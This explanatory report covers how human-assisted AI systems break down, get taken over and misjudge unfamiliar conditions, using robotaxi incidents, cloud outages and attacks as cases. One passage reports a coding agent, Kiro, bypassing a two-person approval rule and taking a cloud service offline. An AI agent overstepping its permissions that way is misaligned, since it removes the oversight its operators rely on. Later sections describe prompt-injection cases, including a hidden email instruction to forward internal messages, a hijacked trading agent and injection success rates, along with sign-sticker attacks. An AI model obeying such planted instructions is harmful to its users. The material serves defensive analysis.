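# How human-assisted AI systems fail: breakdown, adversarial takeover and unfamiliar situations

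## What is a human-assisted AI system, and how can it fail?

A human-assisted AI system is one that performs a task but depends on a person to supervise, advise or replace it in some situations. Examples include a car that steers itself while its driver watches the road, a robotaxi that can call a control room when roadworks block its lane, and a software agent that edits files unaided but stops for approval before deleting any. The person, together with the controls and procedures they need, is the system's human fallback. In a handover, the system passes control to the person.

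This report covers three kinds of failure. In a breakdown, the system stops performing its function, with no attacker involved. In an adversarial takeover, an attacker makes the system serve the attacker's ends. In a failure to generalise, the system runs normally but acts wrongly because conditions differ from those its developers trained or tested it on.

### One journey

All three failures could happen on a single drive across Belgium. In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises. Belgium had accepted the Dutch approval by June, according to *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), a letter from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) to transport ministers. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for an EU vote on the software. A car with this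 software "is not self-driving", according to RDW, and the driver remains responsible throughout.

In a car with this kind of software, a breakdown could be the driving computer losing power on the motorway. A chime would sound, the steering assistance would stop, and the driver would have to steer at once.

Now suppose the computer keeps running, but an attacker has broken into the channel the manufacturer uses to send the car instructions. The car signals, changes lane and leaves at an exit the driver did not choose. Every component works, and the screen may show a normal route, since the attacker may control the screen too.

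Or suppose that nobody interferes and the car crosses the language border. Signs for "Luik" become signs for "Liège", the same city. Off the motorway, the small plate under a no-entry sign changes from "uitgezonderd plaatselijk verkeer" to "excepté circulation locale", both of which mean "except local traffic". If the developers trained the software mostly on Dutch plates, it may misapply the exception and turn into a street closed to through traffic, without slowing down or showing a warning on the screen. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and conditions of use a distribution shift.

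The chime alerts the driver that the computer has stopped working, but the driver gets no warning about the attacker or the misread plate. The driver will catch those only by watching the road and knowing where the car should be going.

### What the person is there to do

The driver in that car is a continuous supervisor, someone who watches the whole time and corrects errors without waiting for a prompt. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary published by the engineering association SAE International, gives the example of a driver who notices that the cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes.

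An on-call helper does other things until the system sends a request, and then supplies information or advice. Robotaxi companies employ such helpers at a distance, an arrangement known as remote assistance. In an example from SAE International, a driverless car stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The software does all the driving throughout.

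An approver accepts or refuses individual actions that the system proposes, as when a person must approve a command before a coding agent runs it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses an imagined airport where an AI system recommends a new landing sequence and the air traffic controller either accepts it or uses a different plan. The idea came from a real incident in December 2023, when a controller under a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

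A replacement operator does the task in the system's place. The operator may be the person in the driver's seat or a remote driver, who brakes and steers over a wireless link. From the outside, remote driving is easy to confuse with remote assistance, but a remote driver must control the vehicle in real time, while a remote assistant can look at a stopped car for half a minute and send it a new path.

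One person often holds several of these roles. The driver on the road to Liège supervises the computer until it fails, then immediately becomes the replacement operator. Someone who leaves a software agent running overnight, with instructions to ask before spending money, approves its purchases but does not supervise anything else it does.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2 the driver must watch the road continuously, because the software does only part of the driving. At Level 3 the software does all the driving within set limits. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond to a request to intervene. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody in the car has to watch or respond.

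SAE International expects a Level 3 user to be receptive, but not to monitor. The user must notice the car's request to take over, much as a person can hear a telephone ring without having watched it. The car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

Driver assistance like Tesla's is Level 2. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for driver control assistance systems, classifies all such systems as Level 2 and states that no responsibility passes from the driver to the car. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4 as long as their remote staff only advise them. SAE International would classify a robotaxi as Level 3 if it relied, even occasionally, on a remote person to get it out of trouble when its software failed.

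The levels describe what a manufacturer intends, and no test measures them. A person asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still officially responsible for standing by to drive, so the level indicates who should be paying attention but not whether anyone is. Software agents have no equivalent scale, and their users mostly define the human's role by choosing which actions need approval.

### Where the system should work, and how it should stop

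Every system below Level 5 has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its makers designed it. The domain can be narrow. SAE International describes a vehicle that works only inside one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so a motorway feature designed for fair weather is outside its domain in a snowstorm, even on a motorway it was designed for.

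Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor these limits themselves and refuse to operate beyond them. This is hard because conditions change gradually. For example, a feature that needs visible lane lines may get through a short faded stretch by following a map or the vehicle ahead, but have to call for the driver if the lines stay faded. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning at the edge of the domain, but they concede that the edge may be difficult to detect and say that how to validate such domains is an open research question.

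Monitoring the official limits will not catch every unfamiliar situation, because the domain is a list of conditions that the manufacturer writes down. A road can satisfy every item on the list and still hold something the training data lacked. The motorway to Liège, for example, is the same type of road, at the same speed and in the same weather, on both sides of the language border. Regulators seem alert to this problem. In June 2026 Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was assessing the Dutch-approved Tesla system "particularly in Finnish conditions". *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum (ITF), warns that scenario tests can give assurance about common situations but struggle with rare ones, for which data are scarce.

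When a trip cannot continue, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver has to bring the vehicle to this condition. At Level 3, the person standing by has to do it, though some cars can do it themselves in easy cases. At Level 4, the car must always be able to do it without human help, for instance by switching to backup power, moving to the hard shoulder, parking with its hazard lights on and calling for help.

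The car may stop in a bad place. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for systems that handle every driving task in June 2026. Under draft guidance for those rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It might end up on the shoulder, off the motorway, in the nearest parking spot or in its lane, so "minimal" risk means lower risk than driving on. Stopped robotaxis have blocked roads and intersections, sometimes for hours, and kept emergency vehicles out, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former safety adviser to the US highway regulator. A software agent may have no safe way to stop. Halting halfway through a database migration can leave the data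 in a worse state than finishing it or never starting.

### Failures that nobody reports

A silent failure looks like normal operation, and the system does not report it. SAE International gives an example of the opposite, in which a camera fault stops a lane-keeping feature from detecting the lane markings. The feature displays a malfunction message and switches itself off, so the driver knows what has happened but has little time to respond.

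In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise said that the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected the reading. The sensors and computer were working, and the car had data that showed the mistake, but nothing in the software's calculations indicated a need to call a person for help.

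Level 2 features can, by design, fail without warning the driver. SAE International says there are events that such a feature "is not capable of recognizing or responding to", and software cannot warn the driver about an event it does not recognise. UNECE acknowledges in its regulation that full compliance with traffic rules may not be possible because the rules vary so much between countries, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. The driver is therefore legally responsible for catching the misread plate near Liège. The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, by hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. UNECE admits that these checks cannot directly detect a wandering mind, so the driver's inattention can go unnoticed at the same time as a software failure.

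### The three failures compared

| | Breakdown | Adversarial takeover | Failure to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | A fault in hardware, software, power or communications | A person who gains influence over the system's commands or inputs | Conditions that the training and testing did not cover |
| **Does the system notice?** | Often, if the part that raises the alarm still works | Often not; the attacker may also suppress or fake alarms | Often not; it may be confident and wrong |
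| **Do many units fail together?** | Usually one at a time, unless they share a network, supplier or update | Possibly all, if the attacker reaches a shared server or a shared weakness | Every copy has the same gap, and fails wherever it meets those conditions |
| **What must the human do?** | Take control at once, or recover a stopped unit | Cut off the attacker and distrust what the system displays | Spot the error without a prompt and correct it |

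Every cell in the row on shared failure has exceptions. A breakdown can affect several vehicles at once. IEEE Spectrum also describes how about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's operations centre and jammed a street. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables several components, vehicles or safeguards together. A failure to generalise can stay hidden for years, then appear across a whole fleet in the week the company moves it to a city with different buses.

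The distinction between breakdown and failure to generalise follows SAE International's definition of a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from working as its designers intended. The definition excludes momentary lapses caused by the inherent limits of a Level 1 or 2 driving automation feature. A cracked camera lens is therefore a breakdown, but if the camera works and the software misreads a French number plate because it was never trained on one, the system has failed to generalise.

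### Mixed cases, and wrong goals

Real incidents can involve more than one type of failure. If a car's camera fails and the software carries on with the remaining sensors, but the developers never tested it without that camera, a breakdown has produced a failure to generalise. Attackers can also exploit failures to generalise. Larwood and colleagues recommend checking for stability, which means that a small change in the input should not cause a large change in the output, and they note that attacks on modern AI systems exploit a lack of it. For example, an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign to make a car misread it, without needing access to the car's computer. A similar attack on software agents is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. An attacker who only wants to stop the car can cause what looks exactly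 like a breakdown, but a restart will not fix it.

The person can also become part of the chain of failures. In the imagined control tower, unusual data at the edge of the system's domain lead to a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in the time available. According to Larwood and colleagues, after several of these the controller may start to ignore the system altogether or accept its advice without understanding it. In the second case, the controller still formally approves the advice but no longer screens it.

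A system can also act wrongly without any of the three failures, when it does what its designers specified but they specified the wrong thing. For example, Tesla's software has a "Speed Offset" feature that lets drivers set a margin above the speed limit. Vimal (2026) reports that Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. According to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026), the maximum margin in Europe was due to fall from 50% to 10% in November 2026. In a 30 km/h zone, that would lower the highest speed the software allows from 45 to 33 km/h.

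A roadside observer could easily mistake one kind of error for another. Avto-magazin's *Teslin FSD dobiva dovoljenja po Evropi, belgijski test pa razkriva nevarne težave* (2026), a Slovenian report on a road test in Belgium, describes a car that generally detected speed signs but did not always obey them. A car doing 40 in a 30 zone might have misjudged which road the sign applied to, or it might have been driving within the earlier, larger margin above the speed limit. The observer would need the car's settings and logs to know which. More training on Belgian roads could correct the misjudgement but would not change the margin. The margin came down because Tesla requested the change and the Dutch regulator approved it.

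## What happens when the system stops working?

When the driving computer lost power on the Belgian motorway, a chime alerted the driver. The computer could not have sounded the chime without power, so another part of the car, with its own electricity supply, had to detect that the computer had stopped and raise the alarm.

A breakdown can start when a memory chip burns out, a program hangs, a cable works loose, a mobile network drops, or a data centre in another country goes offline. The consequences depend on how quickly another component detects the fault and what the designers arranged to happen next.

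### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. Suppose the driving computer sends one to the brake controller every tenth of a second, and the brake controller raises an alarm after three missed messages. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres per second, so it travels about 9 metres before the alarm. Designers could cut that distance to about 3 metres by reacting to the first missed message, but then one late message could make the car brake for no reason.

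A watchdog timer does a similar job inside a single computer. It is a counter, usually on separate hardware, that runs down towards zero, and the program must keep resetting it. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the processor or triggers a stop.

Both devices are good at detecting when a system has stopped sending signals, but bad at detecting when its output is wrong. If a programmer puts the reset instruction in a small routine that runs on its own schedule, that routine can keep resetting the counter while the main calculation is stuck. Some watchdogs therefore require the program to solve a small arithmetic problem correctly, but this mostly shows that the processor can still do arithmetic. The Cruise robotaxi that misjudged the length of a bus in March 2023 would probably have passed every such test.

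### Switching off, carrying on or doing less

When a fault occurs, a fail-safe system enters a state that should be harmless, usually by stopping. On a train, air pressure in a pipe keeps the brakes released, so a burst pipe stops the train. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, usually because it has a backup. Aircraft flight controls need this because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Graceful degradation means that a system keeps working with reduced performance, as when a car with a failed sensor continues at a lower speed.

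Manufacturers and researchers use these words loosely. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that publications on automated driving often left them undefined, as did most automotive safety standards. A claim that a car is "fail-operational" therefore means little until the manufacturer says which functions keep working, after which faults and for how long.

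The right design also depends on whether a person is ready to take over. A Level 2 feature can switch off because the driver is already watching the road, but a driverless car must keep enough of its systems working to come to a stop.

Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had a detailed scheme for graceful degradation. It appears in the investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The car's software monitored critical hardware and software and assigned any malfunction to one of five degraded states:

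| State | What has gone wrong | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Work until the end of the shift |
| **2** | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| **3** | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| **4** | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the backup system and steer clear of places such as intersections |
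| **5** | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in its lane |

A car with a more serious fault is likely to stop in a more dangerous place. A car in state 5 cannot look for a safe spot, so it stops in a traffic lane and stays there with its hazard lights on until staff collect it.

### Why a second computer helps less than it seems to

Engineers usually protect a system against faults by duplicating its critical parts. Suppose a car has two steering computers (called channels), and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

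Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a fault in a shared power supply. The chance of a shared failure is then 5% of 1 in 10,000, or 5 in a million per hour. The other 95% of failures will occasionally coincide by chance, but that adds less than 1 in 100 million. The total is therefore still about 5 in a million per hour, some 500 times higher than for independent channels. The second computer makes a complete loss of steering about 20 times less likely, compared with 10,000 times if the channels failed independently.

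A fleet of 1,000 of these cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have a double failure about once every 27 years if the channels were independent. With the shared causes, it would have one every 20 days.

A third identical channel would barely help, because whatever disables two channels will probably disable the third. Reducing the fraction of failures that the channels share helps much more. Cutting it from 5% to 1% lowers the risk to about 1 in a million. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. It is hard to measure because double failures are rare, so engineers often estimate it from a checklist of design features. The 5% is only an illustration.

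A backup can also fail long before anyone needs it. If a mechanic tests the second channel only once every 1,000 hours, there is on average about a 5% chance that it has already failed when the first one fails. This brings the risk back to nearly 5 in a million per hour, even if the two channels share no causes of failure.

Software is an especially difficult shared cause of failure. Two copies of one program will generally make the same mistake when given the same input, so a second copy of a neural network protects the car from a burnt-out chip but not from a misread sign. Separately written programs help less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to one specification and ran a million tests on them. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures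 had been independent.

### When stopping is not safe

In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco with a passenger in the front seat. According to the passenger's account in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), for about ten minutes, as the vandals shattered the windscreen, the passenger could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car. Staying still was the wrong outcome in that case, whereas in the Cruise collision of October 2023, the car had already stopped and the serious mistake was to move again.

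Most of what is known about that collision comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from the two reports and advised readers to assume that both presented Cruise as favorably as possible. Exponent's timings are probably the most reliable part because they are based on the car's video and sensor data, although Cruise redacted much of the technical detail.

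At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away from a traffic light side by side. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise software had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

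The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent, braking at that instant would barely have avoided hitting her. The software sent its first braking command about half a second later, after detecting something in the space ahead, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Koopman objects that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time.

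The car ran over her and stopped within two seconds. Its software had registered a collision and then had to determine the type. It used the most recent tracking data, but the lidar sensors had detected little more than her raised leg just before the impact, and the data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The software therefore classified the crash as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, with no further movement. For a side impact, the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

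The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the location as a stopping place. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the pedestrian underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never identified them as a person's.

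The car's fault monitoring finally stopped it. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel rotated at a different speed from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction, put the car into a degraded state and stopped it 8.8 seconds after the first contact. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. In this report's terms, the collision was a failure to generalise. It is relevant to breakdowns because of the pullover, which Cruise had designed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. That manoeuvre is safe only if the car has an accurate model of what is around and beneath it, and a collision is one of the events most likely to make that model inaccurate.

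The remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it had been moving again for up to three seconds, and their video seems to have lagged slightly. About a week later, a Cruise employee interviewed them and took notes. One operator described seeing the pedestrian land on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel never spoke to either operator because one declined an interview and the other did not reply.

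Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. The notes support a slightly weaker claim, that the operators had seen and heard enough to suspect it. But there is no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. Cruise first classed the crash as minor. More than six hours passed before an engineer, using the remote centre's data, told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it.

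Koopman proposes that the car stay put after a collision until a remote assistant has had a brief look. A stationary car blocks traffic, and other drivers may run into it. Cruise had already been heavily criticized for stranded cars, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. Still, waiting half a minute would have done little harm on a city street with a 25 mph limit, and it would have given the operators time to see where the pedestrian was. Their fast connection didn't help prevent the dragging because the software did not wait for them.

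### Robotaxis with flat batteries

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's Independence Day festivities (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). After the fireworks, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Some ran out of charge in the traffic and needed towing. Waymo confirmed this but did not say how many (Barmann, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, 2026).

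Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the jam flat batteries caused. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) calls them the main cause of hours of gridlock, which goes well beyond what Waymo has confirmed. The bridge was also closed, and far more people had driven to the fireworks than the city expected. Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo for blocking key roads. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called Waymo's cars only one part of a "stew of bad things", even though he wanted regulators to consider banning them from major events.

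An empty battery ought to be among the easiest breakdowns to prevent, because the charge falls gradually and the car measures it continuously. Once the battery is flat, though, the car cannot carry out most of the responses in Cruise's table, such as pulling over or creeping out of an intersection. A remote assistant cannot help either, because the car needs a tow truck, which has to get through the jam that the car is making worse.

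The batteries also show how separate parts can fail for the same reason. Each car has its own battery, and on an ordinary day they would run flat independently. On 4 July the same traffic jam was draining all of them. A stalled car may also have drained the batteries of the cars behind it further by making them wait longer. One defence is to send cars away from a crowd while they still have enough charge for a very long delay, but that has to happen before the roads out are full.

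Several of the human fallbacks also had trouble. Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a robotaxi without communications cannot get help. Waymo cars have manual overrides for public safety staff, but Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that these reportedly "did not work as designed" that night. He asked for a working override system and for proof that robotaxis can handle large incidents. They had already blocked streets during the power cut of December 2025. By the end of July there was also a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

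### When a cloud service goes down

Most software assistants run on somebody else's computers, so they can break down while the user's own machine is working. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault hit Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to a large share of the internet. It began with the database service DynamoDB in the company's Northern Virginia region.

According to Amazon's public account, the fault was in the program that kept the database's internet address up to date. Amazon ran three copies of the program in separate locations, so that the loss of one would not matter. One copy fell behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a new one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand. The redundancy was part of the cause, since this conflict could only happen with more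 than one copy running.

The database was back in under three hours, but some services that depended on it did not recover until the next afternoon. Perplexity, an AI search engine, went down, and so did Amazon's Alexa voice assistant for many users. People could do most of that work themselves, for example by reading the results from an ordinary search engine or using a light switch.

Many call centres were in a worse position because Amazon Connect, the software they use to route calls to staff, was failing too. Callers got busy tones or silence, and some staff could not log in. A company that had planned to transfer customers from its chatbot to human staff through Amazon Connect could have lost both the chatbot and the human fallback to the same fault.

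Amazon's engineers had built its support site to bypass an account-checking component if that component did not respond. During the outage the component responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not work and legitimate customers could not get in to report problems. A watchdog that checks only whether a component responds would miss the same kind of fault.

A month later, on 18 November 2025, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. Both websites relied on Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. Someone who kept one assistant as a backup for the other could therefore lose both at once, even though the two belong to competing companies and run on different models. Cloudflare's engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file that the network uses to recognise automated visitors. The file was now too big for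 the software that read it, and the software crashed on machines around the world. For a while the network kept recovering and failing again, so the engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

Whether people can do the work by hand during an outage like this depends largely on the job. A programmer still has the code and can keep working on it, though more slowly, and less well if their skills have faded. But a support desk with five staff, however skilled, cannot handle the hundreds of customers its chatbot normally serves at the same time.

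A breakdown can also leave a job unfinished. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and loses its connection to the model before recording the payment. The person or restarted agent that picks up the job may pay the supplier again. Developers can prevent this by making the agent log each step before and after it acts, and by giving each payment a unique number that the payment system will accept only once. A person can then see in the log that the payment went through and continue from the next step.

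## How can an adversary take the system over, and what prevents it?

In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers briefly mistook a breakdown for an attack. The opposite mistake, treating an adversarial takeover as a breakdown, is more dangerous because the attacker can still get in the same way after operators restart the computer or switch to a backup.

Attackers have four main routes into a human-assisted AI system: its software and network, its sensors, the text it reads, and the people who operate or help it. An attacker who breaks into the software or steals an operator's login can keep control for days. A doctored road sign or planted email usually causes a single error, but every copy of the system that processes the same sign or email may make the same mistake.

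### The software and the network

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile phone connection. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who had agreed to the experiment, was driving it on a motorway near St. Louis. The researchers ran the wipers, turned up the radio and then cut the transmission, so the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. They also disabled the brakes when the Jeep was off the motorway. The mobile connection gave them access to the entertainment system, which had a path to the network that carries commands to the engine and brakes.

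Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. Owners had to install the fix from a USB stick or visit a dealer. At the time, Miller and Valasek could turn the Jeep's steering wheel only in reverse gear. A car with driver assistance accepts steering commands from a computer at motorway speed, so a comparable break-in could let an attacker steer it at that speed.

A break-in is worse if it works on a whole fleet. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys remotely controlled four-legged robots. Some robots made by Unitree had a weakness in credentials shared by the whole fleet, and researchers demonstrated an attack that could spread from robot to robot over Bluetooth. Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic key, so a thief who extracts one robot's key cannot use it to command the others.

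An attacker may be able to make a four-legged robot fall without sending it a command. The robot has to keep its balance continuously, and Sabouri notes that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step and fall on a staircase. However, much of the survey's evidence comes from cars, drones and factory robots, and only 15 of its roughly 130 sources tested four-legged robots directly.

### The sensors

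An attacker can also change what a system's camera sees without tampering with its computer. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. But they had trained the classifier themselves, and no car acted on its output.

Tests on real vehicles gave mixed results. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a small piece of tape to make a 2016 Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate. The attack did not work on a newer version of the camera system. In 2025, a team led by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tried published sign attacks on the sign-recognition features of several commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular features, but overall success rates were much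 lower than the original papers suggest.

The team's explanation was that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. To hide a stop sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent recognition during the whole approach, not just in most frames. The same memory could help an attacker who puts up a false sign, since the car would need to misread it only once.

Attacks of this kind normally end once the car has passed the sign, so the attacker cannot steer the car to a destination or make it do something else a kilometre later.

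### Text that the system reads as instructions

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it works on as one stream of text. It has learned to follow instructions, but nothing in the stream reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from those in a document. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in a document the model will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages. An agent asked to summarise the inbox reads this instruction and may follow it.

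Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites a vulnerability of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. The vulnerability, known as EchoLeak, let an attacker extract private data without the user clicking on anything. Security researchers found it in 2025. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected.

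Robots and cars that use vision-language models, which process images and text together, can read instructions planted in their surroundings. *CHAI*, a 2025 study from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, used an algorithm to choose the wording and appearance of printed signs. In simulated driving, the signs changed the model's decision in about four-fifths of trials. They also misdirected a small real robot car. Unlike Eykholt's stickers, which looked like meaningless patches, these signs had words that passers-by could have read and questioned.

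The effect of an injection usually ends with the task. It can last longer if the agent saves the planted text in its long-term memory, or if the attacker gets the agent to run a program on the user's computer. In the second case, the attack continues through the program, so deleting the email that contained the injection will not stop it.

### The people

A person who steps in when an AI system fails needs a way to give it orders, and an attacker who gains access to that channel can give orders too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 documented incidents in which the interaction between people and AI agents went wrong. In one, an attacker got into the dashboard of a cryptocurrency-trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ETH, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet.

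The agent had no obvious reason to object, because the instructions came through the channel its operators used. Wang and colleagues classify the case as limited visibility, meaning users could not tell what the agent was doing or about to do. A dashboard showing pending transfers would have helped only if somebody had been watching it, or if it had sent an alert to a device the attacker did not control.

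Stolen access lasts until somebody revokes it. Deceiving the operator is less dependable, since the attacker has to keep the deception going, but it does not require a password. An attacker who alters the video feed can get an honest operator to drive the robot into a wall. Merely degrading the feed may be enough to cause an accident. Some operators steer robots through virtual reality headsets, which can cause nausea if the image lags behind their head movements by more than about 20 milliseconds. Sabouri argues that a mildly sick operator might still manage a wheeled robot but could topple a legged one on difficult ground.

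### Why a good average offers little protection

Suppose a camera system misreads one road sign in a million. A driver who passes 200 signs a day would encounter a misreading about once every 14 years on average. An attacker with the same system can test altered signs in a garage until one works, then put it up at a junction. The system may fail almost every time at that junction, while the average error rate for the whole fleet barely changes.

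The philosopher David Danks made the same point about military systems in IEEE Spectrum. Somebody has to calculate the "noise" that fools an image classifier, or place the tape carefully, so such an input is unlikely to arise by accident in ordinary life. But an enemy with time and a motive will look for one. Testing a system on a large random sample of normal conditions is therefore a poor way to predict how it will perform under attack.

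Repeated attempts also help the attacker. According to figures VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

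If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 86% of the time in ten attempts and almost always in 200. The actual success rate rose more slowly with repeated attempts, which suggests that some test scenarios were easy to break and others resisted every attack. An attacker who can choose the target will look for the easy ones.

### Keys, signatures and permissions

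A digital signature protects a system against false updates. A car's manufacturer, for example, signs each update with a private key, and the car checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If anyone changes even one character of the update, the check fails. The car should also reject old updates with valid signatures, or an attacker could reinstall a version with a known weakness. Commands need a similar check, plus a number that the system accepts only once, so that an attacker can't reuse a recorded command.

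Sabouri rates protections for communications at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, meaning they are in or close to field use. Defences for robots' perception and for their operators mostly score 3 to 5 and are still largely confined to the laboratory.

A signature shows that a message came from someone with the right key, but not that the system should follow it. The trading agent's attacker used a legitimate dashboard, and an email with a hidden instruction can come from a genuine address. Signatures also don't help with inputs that have none, such as stop signs.

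Limited permissions reduce the damage when an attacker gets in. If the payment system had allowed the trading agent to send only 1 ETH a day to unfamiliar addresses, the attacker would have got about $1,900 on the first day instead of $106,200. The limit has to be in the payment system, because injected text may cause the agent to ignore a limit that is only written in its instructions.

Permissions tend to grow when nobody monitors them. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. No attacker was involved, but anyone who had hijacked the agent that day would have had the same access.

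Separating reading from acting is a particularly useful restriction for an assistant. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and take actions for its user. An agent that can read the inbox but cannot send anything has much less opportunity to leak its contents, but it also cannot answer the user's email, which many people want an assistant to do.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

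The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023 as a way around this trade-off. One language model plans the task without seeing any untrusted text, and another reads the untrusted text but cannot act. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this idea.

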